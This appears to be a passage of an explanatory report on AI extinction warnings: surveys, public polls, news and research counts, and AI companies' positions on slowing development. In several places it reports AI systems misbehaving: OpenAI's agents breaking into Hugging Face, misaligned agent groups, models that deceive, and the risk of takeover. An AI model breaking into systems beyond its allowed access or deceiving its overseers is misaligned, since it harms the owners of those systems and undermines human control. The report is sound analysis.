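Koçak and colleagues describe a choice between seeing AI as something engineers design and can predict, and seeing it as a process that produces abilities and failures nobody foresaw. Field found a similar split between experts who saw AI as a controllable tool and those who saw it as an uncontrollable agent.

This should be encouraging, because evidence can in principle settle disputes about causes and forecasts. But an earlier project that brought opposing experts together for months produced little agreement. Podcast guests are also an odd sample, because Fridman chose them and a guest who reached several conclusions about extinction appears in hundreds of pairs. The study also compares optimists with pessimists about each danger separately, so it doesn't test the distraction claim. Two people could agree about the probability of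 extinction but, because their values differ, disagree about whether it deserves more attention than discrimination.

### Christiano and Hinton in November 2026

Some well-known researchers are far more alarmed than the typical respondent in any broad survey. In September 2026 Paul Christiano, who helped develop the method of training AI on human feedback, saw a "meaningful risk" of "catastrophic and irreversible loss of control in the very near term" (Chivers, 2026, *Top AI pioneers reaffirm Anthropic researcher’s human extinction warning*). Forbes Australia reported that in November he told the audience at the Hinton Lectures in Toronto that there was "a high risk of an AI takeover within the next three years". Hinton said at the same event that superintelligence was closer than expected and that nobody knew how to keep it under control.

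Respondents to the 2023 survey expected a much slower pace. Together, they gave a 10% chance that machines would outperform humans at every task by 2027 and a 50% chance by 2047. Christiano's three years end in 2029. However, the 50% date had moved 13 years closer since the 2022 survey, so they could easily have changed their minds again by the time of the lectures.

A warning from Christiano can't show that most researchers agree with him, because speakers at a public lecture are not a sample of the field, and a profession with tens of thousands of members will always include some who are very frightened. Surveys have a different weakness, which is that they count everyone equally. Christiano has spent years working on how to control AI, but in the 2023 survey his answer would have counted for no more than that of someone who couldn't remember ever having thought about it.

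## Opinion polls of the public

Polls have put the share of Americans who take the danger of extinction from AI seriously as low as 4% and as high as 73%. Some of that gap reflects changes in opinion between 2023 and 2026, but most of it comes from pollsters asking different questions. When a pollster has repeated a question, the answers have usually changed much less. Even people who expect AI to end humanity seldom rank AI among their top political issues.

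### YouGov's repeated question

Our World in Data points out that comparable polling on AI over long periods is rare, because most surveys capture a single moment. The most useful series on extinction comes from the polling company YouGov, which asks Americans how concerned they are that AI "will cause the end of the human race". YouGov's *How concerned, if at all, are you about the possibility that AI...* (2023) gives the result for April 3, 2023, within a week of the pause letter, when 19% were very concerned and 27% somewhat concerned. These are the totals up to spring 2026:

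| Date | People polled | Very or somewhat concerned |
|---|---|---|
| April 2023 | 20,810 | 46% |
| November 2023 | 1,989 | 43% |
| November–December 2024 | 1,110 | 36% |
| March 2025 | 1,132 | 37% |
| June 2025 | 1,112 | 43% |
| March–April 2026 | 1,099 | 45% |

YouGov found that the share of people who were not at all concerned grew from 17% to 23% between April and November 2023. By the end of 2024, the share who were concerned had fallen to 36%, according to a report on YouGov's survey by the marketing site MarketingProfs. Concern was higher, at 49%, among people who said they knew a great deal about AI. By spring 2026, overall concern had returned almost exactly to where it started.

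YouGov (2025) gives a margin of error of four points for the March 2025 survey. A difference between two surveys of that size has to be nearly six points before chance becomes an unlikely explanation. The rise between March and June 2025 only just exceeds that threshold, but the nine-point rise from late 2024 to spring 2026 exceeds it easily.

The fall in concern is what one would expect if the credibility claim were true, since people heard in 2023 that AI might kill everyone and then nothing of the sort happened. The recovery is harder to reconcile with the claim. A defender could still argue that repeated warnings kept concern from rising well above 46% during three years in which AI improved so much, and the polls don't rule that out.

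Neither Yudkowsky and Soares's book, published in September 2025, nor the Future of Life Institute's statement on superintelligence, released that October, seems to have raised concern much among the general public. Concern had already recovered to 43% by the end of June, and it rose by only two points over the next nine months.

The poll results are not perfectly comparable. The 2023 polls covered adults, while those from 2025 onward covered only adult citizens. In the spring 2026 survey, YouGov (2026) put the extinction question last in the published questionnaire, after questions about deepfakes, weapons, job losses and conscious machines. Those earlier questions may have made people more worried about extinction or made it seem far-fetched by comparison.

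YouGov's surveys also bear on the distraction claim. Between March and June 2025, while concern about extinction rose by six points, the share of Americans who were very concerned about deepfakes rose from 58% to 63%. The shares very concerned about dependence on technology, loss of creativity and fewer face-to-face meetings also rose by five points each. In spring 2026, all four shares were within a point of their June 2025 levels.

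People worried far more about the present harms of AI than about extinction. In a spring 2026 YouGov poll, 63% were very concerned about deepfakes, 54% about privacy and 45% about jobs, but only 18% about the end of the human race. Among the 15 dangers listed other than extinction, the lowest figure was 37%, for the reinforcement of social biases.

Fear of extinction and other fears about AI rose together in polls, whereas the other fears should have fallen if fear of extinction displaced them. This fits what Hoes and Gilardi found in their experiments. However, something else, such as the spread of AI into daily life, may have raised both, and polls cannot measure how worried people would have been about deepfakes if nobody had mentioned extinction.

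### Liberals and conservatives

The overall figures don't show a political split that has emerged since 2023. That year, 42% of liberals and 45% of conservatives were concerned about AI ending humanity. By September 2026, the share had risen to 61% among liberals but had barely changed among conservatives, at 44%, according to YouGov's *Liberals are increasingly likely to worry about AI ending humanity*.

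Much of the political gap may be recent. In a YouGov poll from April 2026, 52% of Democrats were concerned, compared with 48% of Republicans and 38% of independents, who were also the most likely to be unsure. Liberals and Democrats are different groups, so the April and September figures don't form a single trend, but a gap of four points in April and 17 in September suggests that the two sides moved apart over the summer.

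Liberals may have become more suspicious of AI because they associate it with President Trump, who promotes it as an economic priority, but this is a guess. If it is right, the association has not reassured conservatives, who were about as concerned in 2026 as they were under Biden.

Other polls find a similar partisan divide. In mid-September, 53% of Democrats, 45% of independents and 29% of Republicans considered AI's risks very serious, according to YouGov's *Many Americans expect big benefits from AI but concerns are rising quickly*. Six months earlier, when Quinnipiac University Poll asked about concern over AI in general for *The Age of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), 49% of Democrats and 28% of Republicans were very concerned. Including those who were somewhat concerned, the totals were 89% and 78%, so the parties differed more in how strongly they worried than in whether they worried.

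Democrats and Republicans differ even less over what the government should do. In a survey of 1,330 adult citizens by the University of Pennsylvania's Annenberg Public Policy Center in February and March 2026, 65% thought the government had done too little to regulate AI, as did majorities of Democrats, independents and Republicans.

### Polls after the warnings of September 2026

Public First polled 2,064 American adults online for Politico between September 13 and 15, just after Coxon's resignation and Hubinger's estimate had made the news. The Express Tribune's *Majority of Americans see risk AI could destroy humanity* (2026) reports that 17% thought it almost certain that advanced AI could eventually destroy humanity, 20% saw a significant risk and 26% a moderate one. In total, 63% saw at least a moderate risk. The figure was 70% among people who had voted for Kamala Harris in 2024 and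 60% among Trump voters.

Politico's poll also measured how many people accept the hype claim. About half of respondents thought AI leaders who warn that the technology could kill humanity genuinely believe it, while 26% thought such statements were marketing, meant to make the products seem powerful or important. The poll did not measure support for the other version of the claim, that warnings help to sell AI whatever the speaker intends.

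Quinnipiac University Poll published another AI survey on September 30, following one in March. The survey found that 73% of Americans were very (38%) or somewhat (35%) concerned that future AI systems could threaten human survival. It also found that 74% had little or no trust in the leaders of AI companies, including 45% who had none.

These polls suggest that many people distrust AI executives but still think their warnings about extinction are sincere. If about half the public thinks the warnings are sincere and 74% distrusts the leaders, at least 24% must hold both opinions, assuming that the two samples represent the same population. Someone who believes that a chief executive sincerely fears the company's product, and sees the company keep building it, has a fairly good reason for distrust.

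When Quinnipiac asked people which worried them more, 52% chose humans using AI to harm humanity and 33% chose autonomous AI agents doing the harm. Malicious use and misuse also topped AI researchers' list of worries in 2024. But the Quinnipiac question forced a choice, and people who picked one danger may still fear the other. CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?*, published on September 18, reports that most Americans worry that AI models will act on their own to harm people.

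More people supported rules than feared extinction. In Quinnipiac's poll, 86% wanted AI companies to meet independent safety standards even if that slowed development. Only 73% were concerned about human survival, so at least 13% must have wanted the standards for some other reason. Engagious' focus groups suggested the same.

The share of people who want AI development to stop depends on the alternatives a poll offers. When Politico's poll offered two options, 48% chose a pause, on the grounds that AI is already good enough, and 31% chose to continue because of the benefits. Quinnipiac offered four options, and 30% wanted companies to stop developing powerful systems until someone could evaluate their safety, while 47% preferred to slow down. CBS News also found that Americans wanted to slow AI down but not stop it. Many people who choose a pause when the only alternative is continuing would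 probably accept a slowdown, so campaigners who cite the 48% as support for a halt overstate that support.

### Before and after September

High figures in September do not show that the warnings raised them. For that, one needs at least an earlier answer to the same question, and the best available comparison shows almost no change. Quinnipiac has asked three times whether AI will do more harm than good in people's day-to-day lives:

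| Date of poll | More harm than good | More good than harm |
|---|---|---|
| April 2025 | 44% | 38% |
| March 2026 | 55% | 34% |
| September 2026 | 53% | 34% |

The large rise came before the warnings. The two-point fall afterward is well within the margin of error, which was 3.3 points for the March survey alone. Other pollsters had already found that the public was pessimistic about AI. Pew Research Center (2026) reports that 52% of adults felt more concerned than excited about AI in June 2026, compared with 50% a year earlier. Gallup and Bentley University found that Americans' attitudes toward AI worsened in 2026 after two years of improvement, and that young adults' attitudes worsened the most. In the Annenberg Public Policy Center's survey early in the year, 42% expected AI to have negative effects on the country over the next decade, while only 17% expected positive effects.

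A question about daily life may not capture the effect of an extinction warning, because someone can become much more afraid of superintelligence without changing their mind about whether a chatbot helps with the shopping. Quinnipiac's 73% figure relates to the danger described in the warnings, but the closest comparison in its March poll is concern about AI in general, which stood at 80%.

Even a sharp jump on the right question would not prove that the warnings caused it. During the same weeks, Americans were learning that OpenAI's agents had broken into Hugging Face, which could have frightened people who had never read Amodei's essay. A midterm campaign was also under way, and voters were arguing about data centers. Similarly, Quinnipiac's flat result does not prove that the warnings had no effect. They could have made people gloomier while something else, such as news of scientific advances,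 cheered them up by the same amount.

The Annenberg Public Policy Center (2026) asked the same core questions about AI in February and March and again in June and July, both times before the warnings. A third poll in the autumn would show whether opinion changed faster after the warnings than before them. It still could not separate the effect of the warnings from that of the break-in, so randomized experiments are better evidence about cause.

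### How the wording changes the answer

In April 2023, YouGov found that 46% of Americans were concerned about AI ending the human race, while the research organization Rethink Priorities estimated that only 4% considered AI the most likely cause of human extinction. Both results can be right, because someone who is concerned about AI but thinks nuclear war is more likely to cause extinction belongs in the 46% but not in the 4%.

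AI also did not rank first when people could choose more than one answer. In August 2025, YouGov (2025) asked people to pick up to three likely causes of extinction. Nuclear war came first with 55%, followed by climate change with 34% and a pandemic with 26%.

"Concerned" is also ambiguous, because one person may answer according to how likely the event is and another according to how terrible it would be. Someone who puts the chance of extinction at one in a thousand could reasonably be very concerned or not concerned at all. Questions about likelihood are less ambiguous and produce lower numbers. In a poll for the magazine The Argument in early summer 2026, 27% of registered voters thought it likely that humanity would go extinct because of AI (Jain, *25% of voters think AI could end humanity and don't care*).

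These are the main results side by side:

| Poll | What people had to say about AI | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Rethink Priorities, April 2023 | It is the likeliest cause of extinction | 4% |
| Jain, May–June 2026 | It is likely to cause extinction | 27% |
| YouGov, March–April 2026 | They are concerned that it will end the human race | 45% |
| Politico, September 2026 | There is at least a moderate risk that it could destroy humanity | 63% |
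| Quinnipiac University Poll, September 2026 | They are concerned that it could potentially threaten human survival | 73% |

More people agree when a poll question commits them to less. Quinnipiac asked whether future AI "could potentially threaten" survival, a much weaker claim than YouGov's "will cause the end of the human race", because a threat may never materialize.

The answer options also affect the results. In YouGov's spring 2026 survey, 18% of respondents were not sure, while only 2% of Quinnipiac's gave no opinion. Excluding the undecided would raise YouGov's figure from 45% to about 55%, so how the polls handled uncertainty could account for roughly ten of the 28 points between them. The rest must come from some mixture of the wording, events in the five months between the polls, and the difference between online panels and Quinnipiac's telephone interviews.

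Poll results are sometimes logically inconsistent. In March 2026 YouGov asked about the possibility that "a technology" would end the human race, and 41% were concerned. A few weeks later the figure for AI was 45%, although concern about any technology, including AI, should be at least as high as concern about AI alone. The four-point difference could be due to chance, or naming AI may raise the figure, as naming a cause seemed to do in the 2023 survey of AI researchers.

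Differences in question wording also prevent a comparison with Britain. On September 10, 2026, YouGov asked Britons in *Do you think the possibility of artificial intelligence (AI) ending all human...* (2026) whether the end of all human life was a "realistic or unrealistic prospect". Respondents could call it realistic without thinking it likely or worrying about it, so the percentage who did would not show whether Britons were more or less worried than Americans. Public concern was also growing in Britain, according to YouGov's *Britons are increasingly worried about the impact of AI*, which appeared in the week of the warnings.

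### Concern and votes

People can agree that AI is dangerous without giving the danger much weight. The salience of AI, meaning how much weight people give it as an issue, was very low before September. In the poll Jain describes, conducted among 3,008 registered voters between May 29 and June 3, 2026, only 6% named AI as one of their two most important issues. A quarter of voters expected AI to cause human extinction but did not name it in their top two.

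If 27% of voters thought extinction likely and 25% thought so without ranking AI as a political priority, only about 2% both expected extinction and ranked AI. That 2% is about one in 14 of the people who expected extinction, compared with about one in 18 among everyone else. Rounding makes these ratios rough, but voters who expected AI to wipe out humanity seem to have been hardly any more likely than others to treat it as a political priority.

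Jain's headline that these voters "don't care" is too harsh, because they could choose only two issues, and a parent who fears superintelligence may still put grocery bills and health care first. Some may expect extinction only in the distant future, or doubt that any candidate would prevent it. Others may have answered "likely" without believing it in a way that affects what they do. The figures are consistent with all of these explanations, and a campaigner would need a different message for each.

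The warnings of September did not make AI voters' top issue in the November midterm elections. About four in ten voters named the economy as the most important issue facing the country and about three in ten named the state of democracy, according to PBS News' *AP Voter Poll* (2026). That left only about three in ten voters for all other issues, including AI. The poll surveyed about 80,000 voters in all 50 states, according to PBS News' breakdown of the vote. Knox (2026) reports in *Exit polls of 2026 voters find Democrats had edge* that NBC's exit polls also found that economic matters concerned voters most.

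AI affected the election through data centers, the buildings full of computers that run it. CBS News' *Data centers were not winners in the 2026 elections* reported that they were a major factor for more than half of voters, though not the most important one. Large majorities opposed building one in their community. When Quinnipiac asked opponents for their reasons in March, 72% mentioned electricity costs, 64% water use and 41% noise.

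The exit poll is some evidence against the claim that extinction warnings distract voters from present harms. Less than two months after the most prominent warnings yet, more than half of voters were weighing data centers, a present and visible harm. Data centers might have mattered even more to voters without the warnings, but an exit poll can't show that.

CBS News concludes that opposition to data centers helped Democrats, because most opponents voted Democratic. But Democrats may already have been more likely to oppose the centers. Most Republicans also did not want a data center nearby, yet they still voted overwhelmingly for Republican candidates.

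## Counts of news coverage, research papers and funding

Newsrooms, laboratories and foundations have limited space and money, so extinction warnings could crowd out work on present harms. Polls can't show whether this happens, but researchers have counted news articles, conference papers, web searches and grants, and found no collapse in attention to present harms. Critics have better evidence of crowding out on the agendas of international meetings.

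### News coverage

For *Global Perspectives of AI Risks and Harms* (2025), Allaham, Kieslich and Diakopoulos collected English-language articles about AI published between January 2022 and October 2024. They used OpenAI's GPT-4o to pick out the articles that mentioned a negative effect of AI and to sort those effects into types. This left 16,312 articles from 157 outlets in 27 countries, each of which could count toward several types.

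| Type of risk | Share of articles |
|---|---|
| Societal, such as job losses and political deception | 50.6% |
| Legal and rights-related, such as privacy and discrimination | 32.9% |
| Cognitive, such as relying too much on AI | 14.2% |
| Content safety, such as violent or abusive material | 8.3% |
| Existential | 7.2% |
| Environmental | 1.9% |

Discrimination alone appeared in 13% of the articles, nearly twice as many as existential risk. That is hard to reconcile with Bode's complaint that the press is obsessed with doomsday, but Bode wrote in 2026, after the count ended. Critics concerned about pollution have a stronger case, since existential risk got almost four times as much coverage as environmental damage. However, the count ended before data centers became an election issue.

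The figures are rough. The researchers couldn't retrieve about three-quarters of the articles they wanted because of paywalls and dead links. GPT-4o's sorting agreed only moderately with that of human coders (0.60, where 1 is perfect), so they reported only the types it recognized most reliably. They also counted a front-page story and a brief item equally, and combined 34 months into one figure, which would hide a burst of extinction stories in spring 2023.

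A category such as discrimination can also include stories that critics of the warnings did not have in mind. *Informing AI Risk Assessment with News Media* (Allaham, Kieslich and Diakopoulos, 2025), by the same researchers and based on overlapping data, compared American outlets by political leaning. Discrimination and toxic content appeared in 36% of articles from right-wing outlets and 25% of those from left-wing outlets. But the right-wing stories included complaints that chatbots were biased against conservatives, while the left-wing stories covered mortgage software that turned down applicants of color and the wrongful arrest of a pregnant woman after a facial recognition error. Coverage of "discrimination" could therefore grow without any more stories about the people Gebru and her colleagues want to protect.

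*How ChatGPT Changed the Media's Narratives on AI* (2024) measures how often articles used language that evokes particular kinds of situation before and after ChatGPT's release in November 2022. The share of articles with at least one reference to danger rose from 37.7% to 44.8%. Language about warnings tripled as a share of the total, while language about people already in a bad situation fell by 39%.

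Of the findings in the news studies, this one comes closest to what the distraction claim predicts, which is that coverage shifts from existing harms to possible future ones. But a warning can be about deepfakes rather than extinction. These figures are also shares, so the number of stories about existing harm may still have risen. And the study compares coverage before and after a product release that came four months before the pause letter, so the extinction warnings of 2023 can't explain all of the change.

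Anthis, Brynjolfsson and Evans (2026), in *Method, Mind, and Morality*, analyzed 371,312 newspaper articles from January 2018 to June 2024 and 1.39 million tweets from verified accounts from January 2018 to April 2023. Their software grouped words that people use in similar contexts. One group on Twitter contained "take over", "destroy" and "wipe out", and others were about bias, lost jobs and abuse. The researchers suggest that growing concern about one risk need not reduce concern about others and may increase it.

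They base that suggestion on theories of how people interpret events, and say they did not measure cause and effect. The trends they chart are relative word frequencies, or shares, for topics found on Twitter. The Twitter data end within weeks of the pause letter and before the Center for AI Safety's statement on extinction, so they miss most of the period that critics complain about. None of the news collections runs past October 2024, so they can't show how the warnings of September 2026 affected coverage.

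### Research papers

Research on extinction and research on present harms come largely from different people. In *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research*, Roytburg and Miller (2025) searched 102,329 papers from 12 conferences between 2020 and 2025 for work on AI safety or AI ethics, using keywords and then a language model. They associate safety with robustness, alignment and long-term risk, and ethics with fairness, accountability and immediate social effects. Of the 6,442 papers they found, 2,874 matched only safety keywords, 2,959 only ethics keywords, and 609 both.

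The two fields produced almost the same number of papers at these conferences, which makes it hard to argue that safety research had displaced ethics research, though it may still have taken something from it.

Roytburg and Miller then examined co-authorship among the 4,564 authors with at least two papers in the collection and found that 83.1% of collaborations stayed within one camp. A chain of five or fewer co-author links connected 16.9% of pairs made up of a safety researcher and an ethics researcher. When they kept the same network but assigned the camp labels at random, the figure was 21.5%.

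They also call the links between the camps fragile, because the best-connected 1% of authors lie on 58% of the shortest routes from one camp to the other. But the figure was still 52.9% when labels were assigned at random. Most of that fragility seems to come from any research network's dependence on a few prolific people, and little of it from a quarrel between safety and ethics. The 83.1% also overstates the divide, since 51% of the authors had published work that matched keywords from both fields.

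This separation could count equally for or against the distraction claim. If few people move between the fields, safety research can't have grown mainly by recruiting ethics researchers. But the fields could still compete for new students, jobs and places at conferences, and a list of co-authors doesn't show what anyone would otherwise have studied. Roytburg and Miller suspect that the dispute over distraction helps keep the two fields apart.

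Counting safety papers also exaggerates the amount of research on extinction. In *AI Safety for Everyone*, Gyevnar and Kasirzadeh (2025) reviewed 383 safety papers, most of them peer-reviewed, and sorted them into eight kinds of risk. They found the papers by searching two databases in November 2023 and following up citations. The largest group dealt with noise and outliers, for example how to keep a classifier accurate when some of its training examples have the wrong labels. The smallest dealt with undesirable behavior by AI systems, and only some of those papers discussed extinction directly.

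Gyevnar and Kasirzadeh's method favored this result. They searched for the word "robust", which brings in many ordinary engineering papers, and left out LessWrong, the AI Alignment Forum and most preprints, where people who worry about extinction often publish. Their review is still a good reason not to assume that every dollar or paper labeled "AI safety" is devoted to extinction risk. They worry that if people come to see safety as being only about extinction, those who doubt the warnings will resist ordinary safety measures too. Counts of papers would not show whether the warnings had done that harm.

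### Searches and grants

An online post from late 2023 is the broadest attempt to test the distraction claim against public data. It covers web searches, social media followers, grants and government policy. Its author works in AI governance and admits to being closer to the people who worry about extinction than to those who focus on present harms.

For the searches, the author took Google data from January 2022 onward on 14 topics, people and organizations associated with present harms. Simply checking whether searches rose after the warnings of spring 2023 would not have been enough, because ChatGPT had made people curious about everything to do with AI. The author therefore used a statistical model to separate the effect of interest in extinction risk from that of interest in AI generally. For ten of the 14, the estimated effect could have been zero. These are the other four, with both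 columns in standard deviations, a measure of how much each topic's searches normally vary:

| Search topic | Change in searches after the warnings | Estimated effect of a one-unit rise in interest in extinction risk |
|---|---|---|
| Copyright | +1.3 | −0.3 |
| AI ethics | +1.0 | −0.1 |
| Algorithmic Justice League | +0.3 | +0.3 |
| Emily Bender | −0.1 | +0.4 |

A rise in searches for both subjects does not prove that they are independent. Searches for copyright grew a great deal after the warnings, but by the model's estimate, interest in extinction slowed that growth. Searches for Bender's name fell slightly, even though interest in extinction is estimated to have raised them.

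These estimates could easily be wrong, as the author accepts, because they depend on the assumption that nothing else connects the topics. Suppose a famous novelist sued an AI company in a month when extinction was out of the news. Searches for copyright would jump while searches for extinction stayed low, and the result would wrongly suggest that one suppresses the other.

If the estimates are roughly right, though, two topics lost attention while a prominent critic of the warnings and an organization that campaigns against biased AI gained it. The post also reports that Bender, Narayanan and Meredith Whittaker, who runs the messaging service Signal, gained Twitter followers unusually fast around the time of the warnings. A critic who rebuts an extinction warning on television becomes better known, but may have to spend most of the interview talking about extinction.

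The author's evidence on funding consists of grants by the Ford and MacArthur foundations to three organizations: the Algorithmic Justice League, AI for the People, and Gebru's Distributed AI Research Institute. The grants listed in the post total $3.07 million awarded in 2021 and $3.28 million in 2023, a rise of 7%, which is less than inflation over those two years. Some of the individual increases were much larger. For example, Ford gave the Algorithmic Justice League $570,000 over five years in 2021, and $1.33 million over three years in August 2023, after the warnings. The author concluded that these groups were not finding it harder to raise money, which seems fair, but the grants don't show that they were finding it much easier either.

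On November 1, 2023, ten American foundations promised a larger sum, more than $200 million, for work on present harms, without saying over how many years. Even this doesn't settle the matter, because nobody knows what the foundations would have given without the warnings. The grants also can't show what has happened in the three years since, in which AI companies and their employees have become far richer and the warnings far more prominent.

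A better test would use a warning that did not coincide with other big AI news. The pause letter is a poor choice because it appeared in the same month as GPT-4. The one-sentence statement of May 30, 2023 is a better one because no release of that size accompanied it. Researchers could count daily stories about biased software or workplace surveillance for some weeks before and after the statement, and compare them with stories about another technology that it did not mention. This would measure only short-term effects, but it would be better evidence of what the warning changed than annual totals are.

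### What gets onto the agenda

Critics' best evidence comes from international meetings. Domínguez Hernández, Katell and colleagues (2024), in *Mapping the individual, social, and biospheric impacts of Foundation Models*, argue that the UK's AI Safety Summit and the G7 countries' Hiroshima process on AI favored speculative catastrophes over harms that researchers had already documented. They call the result a "visibility gap". They also consider it unfair, because AI does the most damage to marginalized communities, who have little say in how governments and companies manage it. Few people at a summit are likely to raise those harms if the organizers leave them off the agenda.

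Domínguez Hernández and colleagues reviewed 167 papers on large AI models, most of them published between January 2018 and July 2023, to show what the agendas leave out. They sorted the harms and risks to individuals, society or the natural world into 14 categories, and found a substantial amount of work on bias and discrimination. They argue that there is plenty of research on present harms but the people setting the agenda pay too little attention to it, so counts of papers can't refute their argument.

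But the researchers can't prove their claim with this review either, because they counted papers and did not measure how much time officials spent on each subject. Most of them work at the Alan Turing Institute, Britain's national institute for AI, and one, Mhairi Aitken, had publicly criticized the extinction warnings in June 2023.

The 2023 post leans against the critics, but its count of part of the summit's program gives them some support. Of the four roundtables on risks, three dealt with subjects related to existential risk, and one covered democracy, human rights, civil rights, fairness and equality together. The organizers said that they did not mean to play down present harms, and that existing international processes and national governments were better placed to deal with them. This is reasonable if those other bodies do deal with them. A biased hiring program in Manchester is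 mostly a matter for British law, while an AI that escapes human control would threaten every country.

The critics are right that a summit has a fixed number of sessions, so a roundtable on one subject leaves less room for another. But fear of catastrophe was a large part of the reason for holding the summit. If there would have been no summit without the warnings, then the warnings didn't take three sessions away from discussion of present harms, and may even have added one. The critics' case is stronger if the summit influenced what ministers and officials worked on once they got home, but the evidence for that has to come from what governments did afterward.

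## What the AI companies say and what they do

The hype and capture claims are accusations against AI companies, so the companies' conduct should be the best test of them. The leaders of four rival companies endorsed slower development on the same Saturday in September 2026, Anthropic later postponed training a model, and subscribers sued all four companies over an apparent deal between them. Actions that require a company to give something up are better evidence than its leaders' statements, because a frightened executive and a calculating one could publish the same essay.

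### Seven companies' positions

| Company | Catastrophic risk | Slowing down | Regulation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Amodei signed the 2023 extinction statement | Called for a coordinated pause mechanism in June 2026 and slower progress in September | Wants compulsory audits and government power to block releases |
| OpenAI | Altman signed it | Endorsed the July 2026 statement; Altman backed slower progress in September | Altman asked for licensing in 2023 and opposed compulsory approval in 2025 |
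| Google DeepMind | Hassabis signed it | Hassabis endorsed the direction of Amodei's September essay | Google opposed a 2024 California safety bill |
| Microsoft | Its technology chief, Kevin Scott, signed it | Its AI chief, Mustafa Suleyman, said in December 2025 that it would drop a system that might escape control | Called for licensing in 2023 |
| Meta | No leader had signed it at the launch | Its chief scientist, Shengjia Zhao, signed the July 2026 statement | Opposed the 2024 California bill |
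| SpaceXAI (formerly xAI) | Musk has warned of extinction since the 2010s | Musk signed the 2023 pause letter and endorsed Amodei's essay in 2026 | Musk supported the 2024 California bill |
| Nvidia | Huang opposes the warnings | Huang wants developers to go as fast as they can | Huang said in 2025 that separate state laws would halt the industry |

Altman has changed course more than once. In February 2015, ten months before OpenAI was founded, he wrote that superhuman machine intelligence was "probably the greatest threat to the continued existence of humanity". In May 2023 he asked senators to create an agency that would license the most powerful models. Two years later he told another Senate committee that requiring government approval before a release would be disastrous for American leadership. By July 2026 he was discussing with White House officials the "need" to slow AI development,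 according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026).

Altman's 2015 post is consistent with sincerity, since he had no AI company to advertise at the time. The reversal on licensing weakens the capture claim, because OpenAI dropped the idea after it had become one of the companies best able to afford a license. But the reversal also suggests that Altman's support for regulation depended on who was in power in Washington.

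Musk's endorsement surprised people in September 2026. Berkowitz (2026), in *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes*, writes that Musk had "pointedly not joined" earlier industry-wide calls for a slowdown. But Musk had signed the pause letter in 2023, the same month he incorporated xAI, and he has called for caution while competing hard ever since.

The change at Meta came from new leaders. Mark Zuckerberg argued in 2024 that releasing models openly was safer, then wrote in July 2025 that superintelligence would raise "novel safety concerns" and that Meta would have to be careful about what it released. LeCun left a few months later. Zhao, the company's chief scientist, signed the July 2026 statement calling for tools to slow AI development if necessary.

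Huang has made the capture claim personally. In June 2025 he said Amodei thought AI was so scary that only Anthropic should build it, which Anthropic denied. Nvidia also does some safety work. In July 2026 it brought Adobe, CrowdStrike and other companies into a joint project on tools for security and safer AI, as Reuters reported in *Tech employees call for US backed global effort to manage risks*. Nvidia can support such tools without losing chip sales, but slower training might cost it a great deal. Huang's position therefore suits Nvidia as much as critics say Amodei's suits Anthropic, though Huang may be just as sincere as Amodei.

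### The July statement

On June 4, 2026, Anthropic became the first leading developer to call explicitly for a globally coordinated way to pause AI development. It also disclosed that its Claude models were writing more than 80% of its code. It feared recursive self-improvement, in which each generation of AI designs a better one faster than people can check the results.

On July 28 employees of the leading companies published *Pacing the Frontier* (2026). They wrote that each company and country was under "intense competitive pressure" not to slow down alone, and asked the US government to support an international effort to develop tools for slowing down together. Such tools would include ways to verify that a competitor had slowed. Ilya Sutskever, who left OpenAI for the rival Safe Superintelligence, commented that the measures would work only if countries adopted them together, and that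 "a bad implementation can make things worse". According to *1,134 AI staff ask the US for a way to pace AI* (Stan, 2026), Anthropic and OpenAI officially endorsed the statement.

The signatories were not asking anyone to slow down yet. Peter Wildeford of the AI Policy Network, who had talked to many of them, said "they don't want a pause" (Nolan, 2026, *More than 1,200 AI workers are asking for Washington's help*). In its endorsement, OpenAI placed the need to slow down "at some point in the future".

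akrolsmir's copy of *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), saved on the first day, lists 1,134 signatories, of whom 533 worked at Anthropic, 330 at OpenAI, 191 at Google and 62 at Meta. That leaves 18 for all other employers, so very few people at Microsoft, Nvidia or SpaceXAI can have signed by then. Almost a quarter of the signatories withheld their names, although the two companies with the most signatories supported the statement. The total later reached 1,386.

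A company gives up almost nothing by asking for the option to slow down later, so the endorsements are weak evidence of sincerity. They also came three weeks after Axios published *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026). In February, for instance, Anthropic had dropped a promise not to train more capable models unless it already had adequate safety measures. Tegmark pointed out to Axios that companies which once broadly prohibited military work now sought it.

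This may not be hypocrisy. A company that thinks stopping alone would only let someone less careful take the lead will abandon promises to stop alone and ask for a joint mechanism, as Anthropic did. But the same argument would be very useful to a company that simply wanted to keep going. OpenAI did at least stop briefly after its agents broke into Hugging Face, when Altman said the company had paused its model training.

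### September 12

Amodei published his essay at 10 a.m. Musk wrote "Dario is right" an hour later, and Altman agreed at 12:30 p.m. At 7 p.m., Hassabis said the details needed work but the direction was correct.

The essay marked a change of position for Amodei too. In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026), he writes that the idea of pausing "made little sense" in 2023, because nobody could have said what to do with the extra time. The models of that year could not act coherently on their own or deceive anyone very well, and he likens studying them for lessons about dangerous AI to studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria. He changed his mind because AI began to speed up AI research around the summer, and because OpenAI's agents showed how a group of misaligned systems could behave. Models now misbehave in informative ways, and he thinks spending an extra year or two studying them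 could greatly reduce the risk.

This is a coherent reason to oppose a pause in 2023 and favor slower progress in 2026. The timing also suited Anthropic. In 2023 it was trying to catch up with OpenAI, and a pause would have kept it behind. By November 2026 Amodei was writing of Anthropic's "commercial lead", and a slowdown that applied to every company would help to protect it.

Berkowitz suggests another motive, that companies may have seen voluntary restraint as their only way to avoid a crackdown whose terms others would set. Senator Bernie Sanders was pushing to force a pause and make the most advanced AI illegal, and members of Congress wanted to stay in session to act on AI before the midterms. An executive facing that pressure would gain by proposing milder rules, whether or not he feared the technology.

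Only one of Amodei's three steps bound Anthropic immediately. The company promised to give outside evaluators continuing access, much like an employee's, so that they could check its safety practices and report incidents. It later began working with such evaluators. This is better evidence of sincerity than the essay, because the evaluators could report findings that embarrass the company. The other two steps, coordination among companies in democracies and then with authoritarian governments, depended on others.

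Amodei also put a limit on how far he would slow down. He argued that if American companies gave up more time than their lead over China, Chinese projects would overtake them. Sacks dared OpenAI and Anthropic to slow down without waiting for the government, and said that if they didn't, "we'll know this was just another bid for regulatory capture".

### The six-week delay

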